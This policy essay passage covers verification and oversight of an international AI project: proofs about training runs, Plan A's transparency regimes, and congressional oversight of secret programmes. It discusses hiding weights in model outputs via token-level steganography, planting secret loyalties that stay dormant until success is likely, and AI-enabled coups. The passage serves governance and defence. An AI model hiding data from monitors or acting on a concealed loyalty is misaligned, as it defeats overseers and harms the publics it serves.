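Such a device is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave, so it would miss a faction that trained a model and used it entirely inside the project. Someone could also carry results out on a disk. Honest runs also differ slightly from one another, and if overseers tolerate these differences, a dishonest operator can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token a model produces. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 200,000 chips at full output could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for doing so. In the meantime, the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap would slow the theft.

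Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more access while the technology is immature. Inspectors who read the code as it runs need no new devices. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips while the parties developed tamper-resistant controls. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A joint project that started next year would probably also have to depend on cleared inspectors until the trusted cluster was ready.

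### Proofs that need no trusted machine

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. The project could use a zero-knowledge proof, like Alice's with the marbles, to show that it had carried out an agreed calculation correctly on secret numbers. It would produce the proof on its own computers, and any member could check it on theirs.

Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and the models in a joint project could be 100,000 times larger.

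Limited retraining is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for retraining that adjusts only a small set of parameters. Each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. The method also ties the proof to the origin of the data and to a stated policy. A project that made its last changes to a model this way could prove what it had done at the stage where a secret loyalty would be easiest to add.

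Liang and colleagues' method proves how a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. Because the developer has to commit before seeing the text, it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. With 512 tokens of text, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof on a real model could take longer.

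The members could use this to look for favouritism. Liang and colleagues describe a test that compares a model's scores on two sets of text, and one set could favour the host state while the other favoured its partners. With 5,000 texts and the 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take about a week on one chip, but the frontier models in a joint project might be nearly 80 times larger. The developer also sees the questions, unlike in a double-blind test, so auditors would need new ones each time.

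### A true record of a disloyal model

Even if all of these checks worked perfectly, they would tell the members only which program and data had produced a model and how much computing the run had used, not whether the model was safe or whose interests it served.

The original batch 41 scheme, for example, needed no false records. If a trusted cluster re-ran the segments involved, it would get exactly the declared result. The members would then have strong evidence that the project had trained the model as described, even though the model was disloyal.

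Dishonest code can also pass a check that reruns the training and compares the weights. Baker and colleagues give the example of a supposed training program that overwrites the weights with values someone has hidden in the data, and so produces the same weights every time. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training, in which each change to the weights follows from the model's errors on the data.

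Like other fixed tests, proofs about a finished model miss any trigger the auditor has not thought of. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin. More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that a rule about operations or test scores may not address the concern that prompted it.

A confirmed training record still makes other checks more useful. A human or AI inspector searching for a secret loyalty needs to know that the data they are examining is the data that trained the model. If the members can establish that, conspirators have to leave evidence of their scheme in the record, where an inspector might recognise it.

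### What the records give away

A hash hides what is in a record, but not when the record appeared. If the project published a hash for every saved copy of the model, a foreign intelligence service could see when training began, how often it stopped and when it ended. With the number of chips from the register, the service could also estimate the size of the run. It would then know roughly how far ahead the project was and when to expect a new model.

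The project could hide much of this by combining each day's hashes into one and publishing it at the same hour every day, whether or not it was training a model. Cleared officials in the member governments could hold the more detailed hashes. The chip register is harder to disguise, since satellites can see a large data centre anyway. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

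Some zero-knowledge proofs, such as those of Liang and colleagues, keep a model's weights secret but require the auditor to know its architecture. Developers often treat the architecture as a trade secret, and Anthropic may redact it from METR's reports. If the public could check these proofs, rivals would learn the architecture too. A joint project might therefore have to restrict the proofs to cleared auditors, even though it is mathematically possible for anyone to check them.

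The full records are the most dangerous to keep. In an archive of 10,000 copies of the model saved during training, the last ones are nearly as valuable as the finished weights. The archive also holds the data and settings that produced each copy, so a thief who reached it would get both the model and the recipe for training it. The project could store the archive in the weight enclave and put the trusted cluster in the same building, so that the copies never had to leave the building. Deleting most of the copies soon after each round of checks would reduce the risk further but leave less evidence for later inquiries.

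## Publishing the research while guarding the weights

A joint project that published its training records would not need sealed machines to read them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends something close to this. It proposes that the United States and China agree to make nearly all AI research public but guard the model weights. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in disaster. It calls its new proposal Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the release in July, Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

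Under Plan A, the two governments would track down almost all advanced chips and place auditors and monitoring devices in each other's data centres. Private companies would still build the models. However much the public sees, the team wants each government to be able to check how the other uses its chips, the weights to be safe from theft by any state, and ordinary customers to still be able to use the best models. The team thinks people learn much more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

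### Four ways to run the research

The team compares four regimes. In the first three, finished weights go from the research sites to separate data centres that only run approved models for customers.

| Regime | What else leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, results and documents | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports by auditors; researchers, who go home | About 47% |
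| Algorithmic security | Nothing | About 14% |
| No large-scale research | Nothing | No new methods to leak |

Filtered transparency puts researchers, their computers, and American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded boundary. Both governments approve the auditors' reports before a redacted version comes out. The team expects most leaks to come from researchers, who remember what they worked on.

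Algorithmic security blocks that route by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. It also stops the reports, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in the wording. Governments would then have to trust the auditors they sent, because the auditors could tell them almost nothing afterwards.

The fourth regime bans AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Inspectors could enforce it by counting chips and visiting buildings, without reading any code. A joint project could adopt it only as a pause, since the project exists to build models.

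### Three databases and a narrow exit

The team recommends total research transparency. Each research site would sort its information into three databases:

- **The opaque internal database** holds the weights, the model's internal states, and some of the data and training settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the developer's own staff.
- **The transparent internal database** holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' reasoning text. Only people on the site can browse it.
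- **The public database** records everything that enters or leaves the site, and anyone can read it.

A researcher at a Korean university might want to know whether a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. She sends her question to the site, where an AI model searches the transparent database and writes a two-page answer. The answer leaves through a channel limited to about 1 megabyte per second, and a copy goes into the public database. She and any foreign intelligence service that reads the copy then know roughly what the developer's staff know about the method.

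The channel could carry about 288,000 100-page reports a day, so almost any method that interested someone would soon be public. Outsiders could also buy computing time at the site, watch a training run and experiment on unfinished versions of a model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

The limit is meant to protect the weights. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that stealing them over the network would take decades. This is true only if the model is enormous or the thief can use very little of the channel. Stealing the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 32 years using a thousandth of the channel, but only 11.6 days using all of it.

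A thief who had hidden pieces of the weights in ordinary answers could collect them from the public copy of all outgoing data, but thousands of other people could search the same files for hidden data. In a discussion at the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that the plan sets precise targets for tracking chips but no limit on how much data someone could hide in the monitored channels. A joint project would need to measure that amount before relying on the design.

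Companies and individuals would bid for space in the channel at a continuous auction. Companies looking for useful methods might outbid an inspectorate with a small budget, so a joint project should reserve part of the channel for its overseers.

"Total" also overstates how much the public would see. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team's reply to a critic who works on policy at Google DeepMind, one of the authors explains that most training data would be in the opaque database, which outsiders could examine only through AI models. In the batch 41 example, they could see that the code repeats one batch twenty times, but they would have to ask an AI what the batch contained. Outsiders would still need an AI inspector, though publication would make it easier to direct.

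### What the leak estimates mean

The team calls the percentages very rough guesses, says its members are not security experts, and invites experts to make their own forecasts. The true figures depend on the kind of progress the researchers make. A new model design may fit on a page, while a huge library of training exercises or software tuned to particular chips is much harder to pass on. The estimates give no time period, so a method that leaks in a week counts the same as one that leaks after two years.

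Even so, the percentages can show roughly what secrecy is worth. Suppose a project and an outside rival start level, with equal computing, and the project makes two years of algorithmic progress. If the rival discovers nothing itself but receives every leak immediately, it will be behind by

24 × (1 − *f*) months

where *f* is the share that leaks. That is about 8 months under total transparency, 13 under filtered transparency and 21 under algorithmic security. Moving from total to filtered transparency gains the project about five months. Gaining eight more requires researchers to live on site and give up contact with the outside world.

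Differences in computing can matter more. At RAND's figure of one halving every eight months, a rival with half the computing is a further eight months behind. A rival with a two-hundredth of it is another five years behind, because making up the difference would take between seven and eight halvings. The choice between publication and secrecy matters much less for a rival that small.

### The argument for publication

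The case for total research transparency has three premises:

1. States will probably obtain many of the important insights anyway.
2. Secrecy leaves judgements about safety to a few people, many of whom have a stake in the answer.
3. Poor regulation is a greater danger than secret AI projects.

If all three are true, governments should accept more leaks in return for better decisions.

History gives the first premise some support. Fuchs and Khan both got past official secrecy, and RAND's experts worried most about human sources. But the team's own estimates imply that strict security could keep 86 percent of progress from leaking, so they really show that secrecy is burdensome. Delaying a leak can also be valuable, and publication would immediately reduce the lead that Forethought wants its project to have.

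Better evidence supports the second premise. Redactions left outsiders unable to check METR's conclusions about Anthropic's acceleration. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment led from Stanford University, reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their flagship models.

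Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who works at METR, supports total research transparency. Outsiders would not have to know in advance which details mattered, and researchers at competing companies could point out dangerous practices. Regulators could also use simpler rules, enforcing a general principle without defining every exception, because many experts would see when a company violated the spirit of the principle.

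Governments could also show the evidence to a group larger than a small closed circle but short of the whole world, such as cleared academics and researchers from several rival companies. The team accepts that this would help, but notes that governments might choose the wrong experts and that companies would still share an interest in resisting regulation. A joint project could reduce the risk of choosing the wrong experts by letting each member choose some of them. The shared interest in resisting regulation would remain if most of the experts hoped to work in the industry again.

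Commenters on the team's reply to Krier disagreed about whether auditors learn more from training code and data or from the weights. One argued that existing techniques for finding cheating and other bad behaviour mostly need the weights, which outsiders could not inspect directly under the plan. The team replied in the main text that code and data are easier to understand than weights, which nobody can yet interpret well. It also noted that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing than training a model from public code. An outside researcher allowed to run tests on the weights inside the site would get much of the benefit of both.

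The third premise depends heavily on the agreement with China. Alexander reports the team's estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive breakthrough. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a team member estimates that such a project would have about 500,000 H100-class chips. The world total at the start of 2029 would be equivalent to 200 million, with about half used for AI research. The secret project would therefore have about 1/200 of the computing power available to open research.

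The team's modelling in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. These figures suggest that secret projects are not the most likely way for the plan to fail. But a deal can collapse for many reasons besides poor regulation, so the figures do not prove the third premise. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

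Publishing the research would also make a collapse of the deal worse. Plan A would place new data centres where the other side could destroy them, so neither country could keep the extra computing if the deal ended. But anyone who had read the published research could still use its methods.

### Help for secret projects, and the loss of a lead

The most worrying leak would be a method so efficient that it made large data centres unnecessary, because counting chips would then give little protection. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks researchers will probably find and publish such a method if they remain free to communicate. The team's answer is to discover fewer methods. Because nobody can take back a new algorithm, regulators would try to make most improvement come from larger training runs, which they can see and stop.

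The team also expects publication to slow the search, because companies have less reason to invest in a method that their competitors will see immediately. It gives the example of models that think in a form people cannot read. Several companies might be tempted to develop them, but if everyone could see the research, each could safely hold off until another made a serious attempt.

Critics doubt this would be enough. The first company to use a method still has a short advantage, and researchers often like to publish for the recognition. On a podcast, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted the point about recognition and conceded that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulation. A joint project could not rely on openness to restrain its researchers either.

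Another reader worried that regulators could not keep up. The reader imagined an American agency with 200 staff noticing that an Indian model had improved in a way the published paper did not fully explain. Two American companies and the Europeans copied something similar before officials had discussed it with India. A company can indeed publish a paper and still omit the detail that makes the method work. The databases would help only if the monitoring devices captured that detail automatically.

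Companies and governments with a lead would lose much of it if they had to publish their research. Krier objects that compulsory disclosure weakens property rights and discourages useful discoveries. The team accepts that profits would fall and regards weaker incentives to find new algorithms as an advantage. Its members care more about avoiding a race than about finding every useful method quickly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is.

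Cotra agrees with the aim but doubts it is feasible, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors and considers it harder to trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Plan A or something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. But the plan's push for transparency has some support in the industry, including from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whose praise is quoted in Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

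Total research transparency is not essential to the plan, according to its authors' comments on the reply to Krier. They would accept filtered transparency, though they think it would work less well. A joint project could therefore reject publication and still use the plan's other measures, such as auditors inside the boundary.

### Research done for show

Total transparency could also discourage honest safety research. A company that tested its model for deception would have to publish embarrassing results, while a competitor that ran easier tests would look safer. The team acknowledges this danger and calls the outcome "safety theater". Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the test results, so a developer would have less to lose by looking for problems.

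A joint project could reduce this temptation by requiring tests chosen by people outside the development team. It could also let outsiders test unfinished models, as the plan proposes, so that developers could not avoid bad results by skipping tests. Staff might still choose harmless research topics or word their notes with journalists in mind. Giving them a short period to investigate a result before publication would encourage franker discussion, though leaders could abuse a longer one.

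### Seeing a danger and deciding what to do

Publishing evidence does not settle who may act on it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan lacks a procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe but American regulators do not, so the two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually agree to a ban. The critic says governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by brute bargaining power, and would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without better rules.

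The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They argued that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of rules would make governments less likely to sign.

This objection is less serious for a joint project, which would have a board and voting rules. Under Forethought's plan, the treaty would have to say whether banning a training method was a major decision, because the United States could otherwise decide on a ban alone. The members could also agree to suspend a disputed method for a fixed period while they examine the evidence, so that a government could not win by delaying the vote.

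Even with clear rules, people can misread or ignore the evidence. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in many of the team's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to companies, officials approve weak safety arguments because they want to succeed, or a leader goes ahead despite a warning. The essay proposes that decision-makers commit to truthfulness, responsibility and repairing the harm they cause.

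A promise of good conduct is hard to enforce when someone is under pressure. A more useful rule would require anyone who dismissed a warning to explain why in writing, and would then let another official suspend the work. The public could read that explanation under total transparency, and the project could still show it to every member government if transparency were filtered.

### Privacy and surveillance

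Plan A would also give governments physical access to much of the traffic in data centres that serve customers, to make sure that nobody uses ordinary AI services for secret research. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could use this access to monitor almost everything if whole economies came to depend on AI. The plan promises to keep no records for some less capable models, but the paper notes that the plan limits these services to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and does little to stop governments from breaking the promise.

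The authors told the critic that the plan would still work with much more private use. In their reply to Krier, they also argue that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the monitoring devices would let foreign governments and the public see the same things. A commenter on the critique disagreed, arguing that the government currently has to obtain records from a company and that direct access to the hardware would remove that step. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports that surveillance was one of the most common objections to the plan.

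A joint project could avoid most of this problem by publishing its own research without monitoring the public's conversations with its models. It would lose one way to detect customers using the models for secret research, but it could limit that risk by restricting who may use them for AI development.

### If the main rival stays outside

Publishing the research would solve several problems that arise in a joint project but not under the US–China agreement. All members could read the training methods, so none would need to spy on the others for them. RAND's clearance rule would no longer keep most of Forethought's founders from seeing the methods. Inspectors would also have less to leak. The project could concentrate its guards, vetting and hardware on protecting the weights and people's private data.

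The protection against rivals carries over less well. Plan A assumes that China has declared its chips and that American auditors can watch them. Forethought's project would start without China, and a European project might include neither the United States nor China. A state outside the agreement could use the published methods in data centres that the members could not inspect. It would have made no promise to leave its chips unused, so it would not need to hide 500,000 of them.

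In the earlier calculation, a rival with twice the project's computing power would catch up under total transparency but remain about a year behind under algorithmic security. The rival's own discoveries would improve its position further.

Kokotajlo also believes that Chinese AI progress largely depends on American progress. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he gives this as a reason for the United States to slow its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For a joint project without China, the same belief is a reason to be cautious about publishing, since the project's discoveries could become China's main source of progress.

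The members could publish less at first and more if the rival joined or allowed inspections. They could also decide which methods to publish according to their purpose. A test for deception helps everyone make models safer, while a cheaper training method mostly helps a competitor catch up. These decisions would sometimes be arbitrary, because a better understanding of how models learn can serve both purposes, so the people making them would need to be independent of the project's leaders.

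### The case for guarding the methods too

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) favours almost the opposite of Plan A: an American project with new data centres and security built in from the beginning, and efforts to disrupt similar projects in rival states. It warns that security takes years to prepare. A government that planned to keep rivals behind by sabotage would have little reason to publish methods that helped them recover. But the rivals would have more reason to spy on the project and sabotage it in return.

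Secrecy can also serve to slow AI progress. The reader who feared a highly efficient algorithm proposed that American and Chinese officials remain in each other's laboratories while governments restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it further a serious crime. Much past progress in AI came from discoveries that companies gave away, such as the design behind modern language models, which Google published. Stopping that exchange would slow the whole field, which the reader considers the main benefit.

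Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably worsen the public's judgement of AI risks, though he was open to them if there was enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn the dangerous method and could each use it secretly. Restricting knowledge to officials protects against criminals and small groups much better than against the states that hold it. Within a joint project, it would also leave the members dependent on the host state's restraint.

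A few beliefs could reverse the choice. Someone should favour publication if they expect computing to remain essential, think inspectors can find nearly all the chips, and doubt that filtered transparency keeps much secret. The case for secrecy is stronger if a rival outside the agreement has nearly as many chips as the project, or if a new method might run on a few ordinary servers. Better evidence about leaks could matter as much. If a project could let its researchers live at home instead of on a fenced site and still lose only 14 percent of its progress to leaks, its extra lead would grow from five months to thirteen.

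A published method can't be made secret again, so a new joint project that is unsure about its rivals should begin with filtered transparency and publish more later. Leaders who benefit from secrecy might keep postponing that change, so the founding treaty could set a publication date for each kind of research and require the members to vote for any delay.

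## What legislatures and publics can learn

If a joint project keeps part of its research secret, most people in the member states will depend on someone else's word about it. Suppose an inspector discovers that the project has trained its model to favour the host state in disputes. The finding gets shorter and harder to check as it travels:

| Reader | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
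| Inspector | The training examples, the code and the staff | Nearly everything, by looking again |
| Cleared official in a member government | The full report, in a secure room | Whether the reasoning holds together |
| Legislators on a secret committee | A minister's briefing | Whether the minister's answers are consistent |
| Public | "Did not comply" | Whether the government does anything about it |

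People along the way may also have reasons to soften the news. The minister, for example, may have persuaded parliament to pay for the project. If there is an 80 percent chance that an unwelcome finding is passed on clearly at each of the three handovers, it has a 51 percent chance (0.8<sup>3</sup>) of reaching the public. If the inspector can also report directly to the legislature, and the two routes fail independently, the chance rises to 74 percent. Legislators are especially useful because they can hear secrets and also cut off money or question a minister in public.

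### Congress and the atomic bomb

The US Congress paid for the atomic bomb mostly without knowing it. Officials first used money that Congress had voted for other purposes, but by 1944 they needed more. *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Statecraft's interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they got it. They briefed seven or eight leading members and asked them to hide $800 million in a spending bill and discourage questions. The money went through under the heading "expediting production". Elmer Thomas, one of the senators they briefed, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about the item.

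The other members could still see that a huge project was under way. By February 1945 it employed about 120,000 people. Members heard about it from their constituents, and rumours of waste and expensive housing were circulating. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, reported a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The memorandum shows that his department had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee visit the site in Washington state and had talked Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military spending, out of a visit. National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* adds that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry.

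That month Patterson asked a House subcommittee to let the department transfer more money to the project. He said it had cost $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war, then declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object. About two weeks later Engel and two colleagues pressed him for more information. Patterson told them he did not know what the project was, and pointed out that eminent scientists and companies were behind it. Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Since the House was about to debate the spending, Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

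Engel had some power because the department needed a vote. But he could not learn from a list of building costs whether the weapon would work or how the president meant to use it. Similarly, a legislature that saw only a joint project's accounts would know the price of the data centres but not whom the model served. Engel and a few others visited the Oak Ridge plant after Roosevelt's death.

The project leaked even though most of Congress was kept ignorant of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, and Soviet spies learned far more about it than Engel did. Still, briefing all of Congress would probably have caused more leaks. One of the few members who knew appears to have told a reporter, and only an appeal to patriotism from the Speaker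 of the House, Sam Rayburn, kept the story out of the press.

### How Congress oversees secret programmes now

Congress has since made rules about whom the executive must inform of special access programmes and covert actions, both of which resemble a secret AI project. Special access programmes limit access more tightly than ordinary classified work does, and covert actions are operations abroad in which the American role is meant to stay hidden.

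| Activity | Who in Congress learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | At least 30 days before it starts |
| The same, with a waiver | For the withheld details, only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee | Case by case |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Normally before it starts |
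| Especially sensitive covert action | The "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each house and on each intelligence committee | Normally before it starts |

The first two rows come from the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which also required annual reports on each programme's costs and milestones. According to a note in the code, that requirement ended after 2021. The 2010 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.07* normally added only the committees' staff directors to the list of readers for waived programmes. The Pentagon kept custody of all the papers. The department replaced that directive in 2024.

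The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) explains the Gang of Eight. Congress created the arrangement in 1980, after President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about an attempt to rescue hostages in Iran until after it had failed. A president who uses it must give written reasons. Within 180 days, the full committees must receive either the information or an explanation of why they still cannot have it.

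None of these members can veto a covert action. They can object to the president, who may reconsider, or try to block the funding. But the CIA can start an operation from a reserve fund, so a threat to withhold money has no effect until the fund needs refilling. To block the money, the eight would also have to tell some of their colleagues why they opposed the operation. Supporters say this is enough influence to matter. Critics reply that the eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the briefing with their committees.

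After a 2003 briefing on the National Security Agency's secret surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of it only after the press revealed the surveillance in 2005.

A member of Congress can make a secret public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate's rules provide a more orderly way: the intelligence committee votes to disclose something, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. A member who ignores the rules risks punishment by colleagues and may get no more briefings.

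These arrangements would need changes for AI. A legislator who cannot bring an expert would be unlikely to notice a false explanation for the label in the batch 41 scheme. The committee should have technical staff with security clearances and be able to question inspectors without a minister present. A 180-day delay is also too long, because a project could train and deploy a model in that time.

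A joint project adds another obstacle to oversight, because intelligence services usually promise not to pass on a foreign partner's information without permission. Governments can cite that promise to withhold information from their own parliaments. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could refuse to give a parliamentary inquiry a list of search terms that the National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence. The government had let an expert of its own choosing read the list and report on it. To avoid the same dispute, the project's founding treaty could let each member brief its own cleared legislators about the project without the other members' consent.

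### When a democracy may keep secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that some policies work only if they stay secret, but citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. He argues that the decision to keep something secret must itself be open to public debate. Under that standard, parliaments would debate which kinds of information the project may withhold, and for how long, before ratifying the treaty. The 1944 spending bill fails this standard because most of Congress did not know that anything was being kept secret.

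Rahul Sagar is less hopeful about oversight in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). If a committee meets in secret, the public cannot judge it either, and the committee might cover up for a political ally or invent a scandal. Sagar concludes that leaks by insiders are often the most credible warning of abuse, although nobody elected the leakers and they may have motives of their own. He considers a leak justified if it reveals a real abuse of power, rests on strong evidence and does no disproportionate harm to security. He thinks the leaker should also disclose no more than necessary and be willing to be named.

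Michael Colaresi's *Democracy Declassified* (2014) argues that leaders can keep an operation secret while it is under way and still have reason to behave, provided that legislators, journalists or freedom-of-information requests can expose it later. Colaresi finds that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind gain more public support for their security policies and do better in international disputes. These democracies may differ in other ways too, so oversight may not explain all of the difference.

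Publishing information after a delay would do an AI project fairly little harm. If better methods keep halving the computing needed to get the same performance about every eight months, a two-year-old method needs about eight times as much computing as the latest one. Some old methods are still in use, so an independent panel would have to check each release. Records of decisions would be safer to publish after two years than training code.

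Delayed disclosure can deter officials from wasting money or skipping a safety test if they expect to answer for it later. It is a much weaker deterrent to someone who plans to use the model to stay in power, because that person does not expect to face voters or a court when the records come out. Somebody has to learn of such a plan in time to act on it.

### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote Plan A, argued in April 2025 that the danger is serious enough to rule out secret development. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that whoever first builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. In its scenario, the leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition, and perhaps being shut down. A few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether the AI is trustworthy,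 and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to ignore. The officials will hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that lacks the goals its makers intended, while the people in charge believe it has them. If the AI does obey them, they will hold power that no small group has held before. Telling the president might not help, because a president who had already agreed to the secrecy would probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

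Kokotajlo used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway and to learn most of the secrets by spying. The essay therefore proposes keeping the weights secret while publishing what the best internal models can do and the argument that they are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use, and staff could criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission.

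Publishing the safety argument would pose much less of a security risk than admitting 10,000 researchers. Under the SL5 draft, the researchers could not connect to the network at all, and a spy among them could use the model's answers to train a copy. Kokotajlo says leaders tend to exaggerate the risks of disclosure. That may be true for general facts about capabilities, which a good intelligence service probably knows already, but it is less likely to be true for a weakness that has not been repaired.

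*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how a small group could use its control of AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. AI could remove that protection in several ways. A head of government could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. Project leaders or officials could keep to themselves the best models for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Or someone inside the project could give the models a secret loyalty, then wait until the armed forces and ministries relied on them.

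The researchers expect secret loyalties to become harder to detect as models improve. A fixed password triggers a crude secret loyalty, and a test might find that password by chance. A more capable model could understand what its hidden master wanted and behave perfectly until it had a good chance of success. Once AI does most of the research, a single executive might order a secret loyalty added without a human accomplice. A disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and inspecting only the newest model would then be too late.

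Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend clear rules against using models to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several bodies that can check one another. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. That would be difficult under Forethought's own plan for an international project, because members would give up unapproved frontier training and might all depend on one family of models.

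### Why insiders are a reason for security too

Strong security makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because doing so requires changing the data, code or weights. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a saboteur gets into a project by the same routes as a thief. They cite a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples could manipulate a model's output. Models still under development are especially exposed, because staff change them often. They are also the most valuable to steal. In July 2025, an official accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

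*AI-Enabled Coups* also calls for strong security, so the two sides agree on more than it first appears. The two-person rule for changes to the weights, for example, does not reduce what the public can learn. Delaney and Acharya, in turn, would require companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models and their plans to protect those models.

A leader who controls security is harder to guard against than an outsider. If the chief executive can appoint the security staff, choose both of the people who must approve a change, and decide who reads the logs, every measure against outsiders also protects the executive from discovery. A joint project could give the power to approve changes and the power to read the logs to people from different member states whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

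### How staff could raise an alarm

Colleagues may notice something wrong long before an inspector does. But an engineer who opens unfamiliar files, copies a few and contacts an outsider to report a problem looks like a spy to monitoring software. At RAND's highest security level, staff who might want to report something would also have few unsupervised conversations.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a formal dissent channel modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A Commission employee who disagrees on a technical safety question can take it to a three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI version, a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' channels only ensure that leaders hear the complaint.

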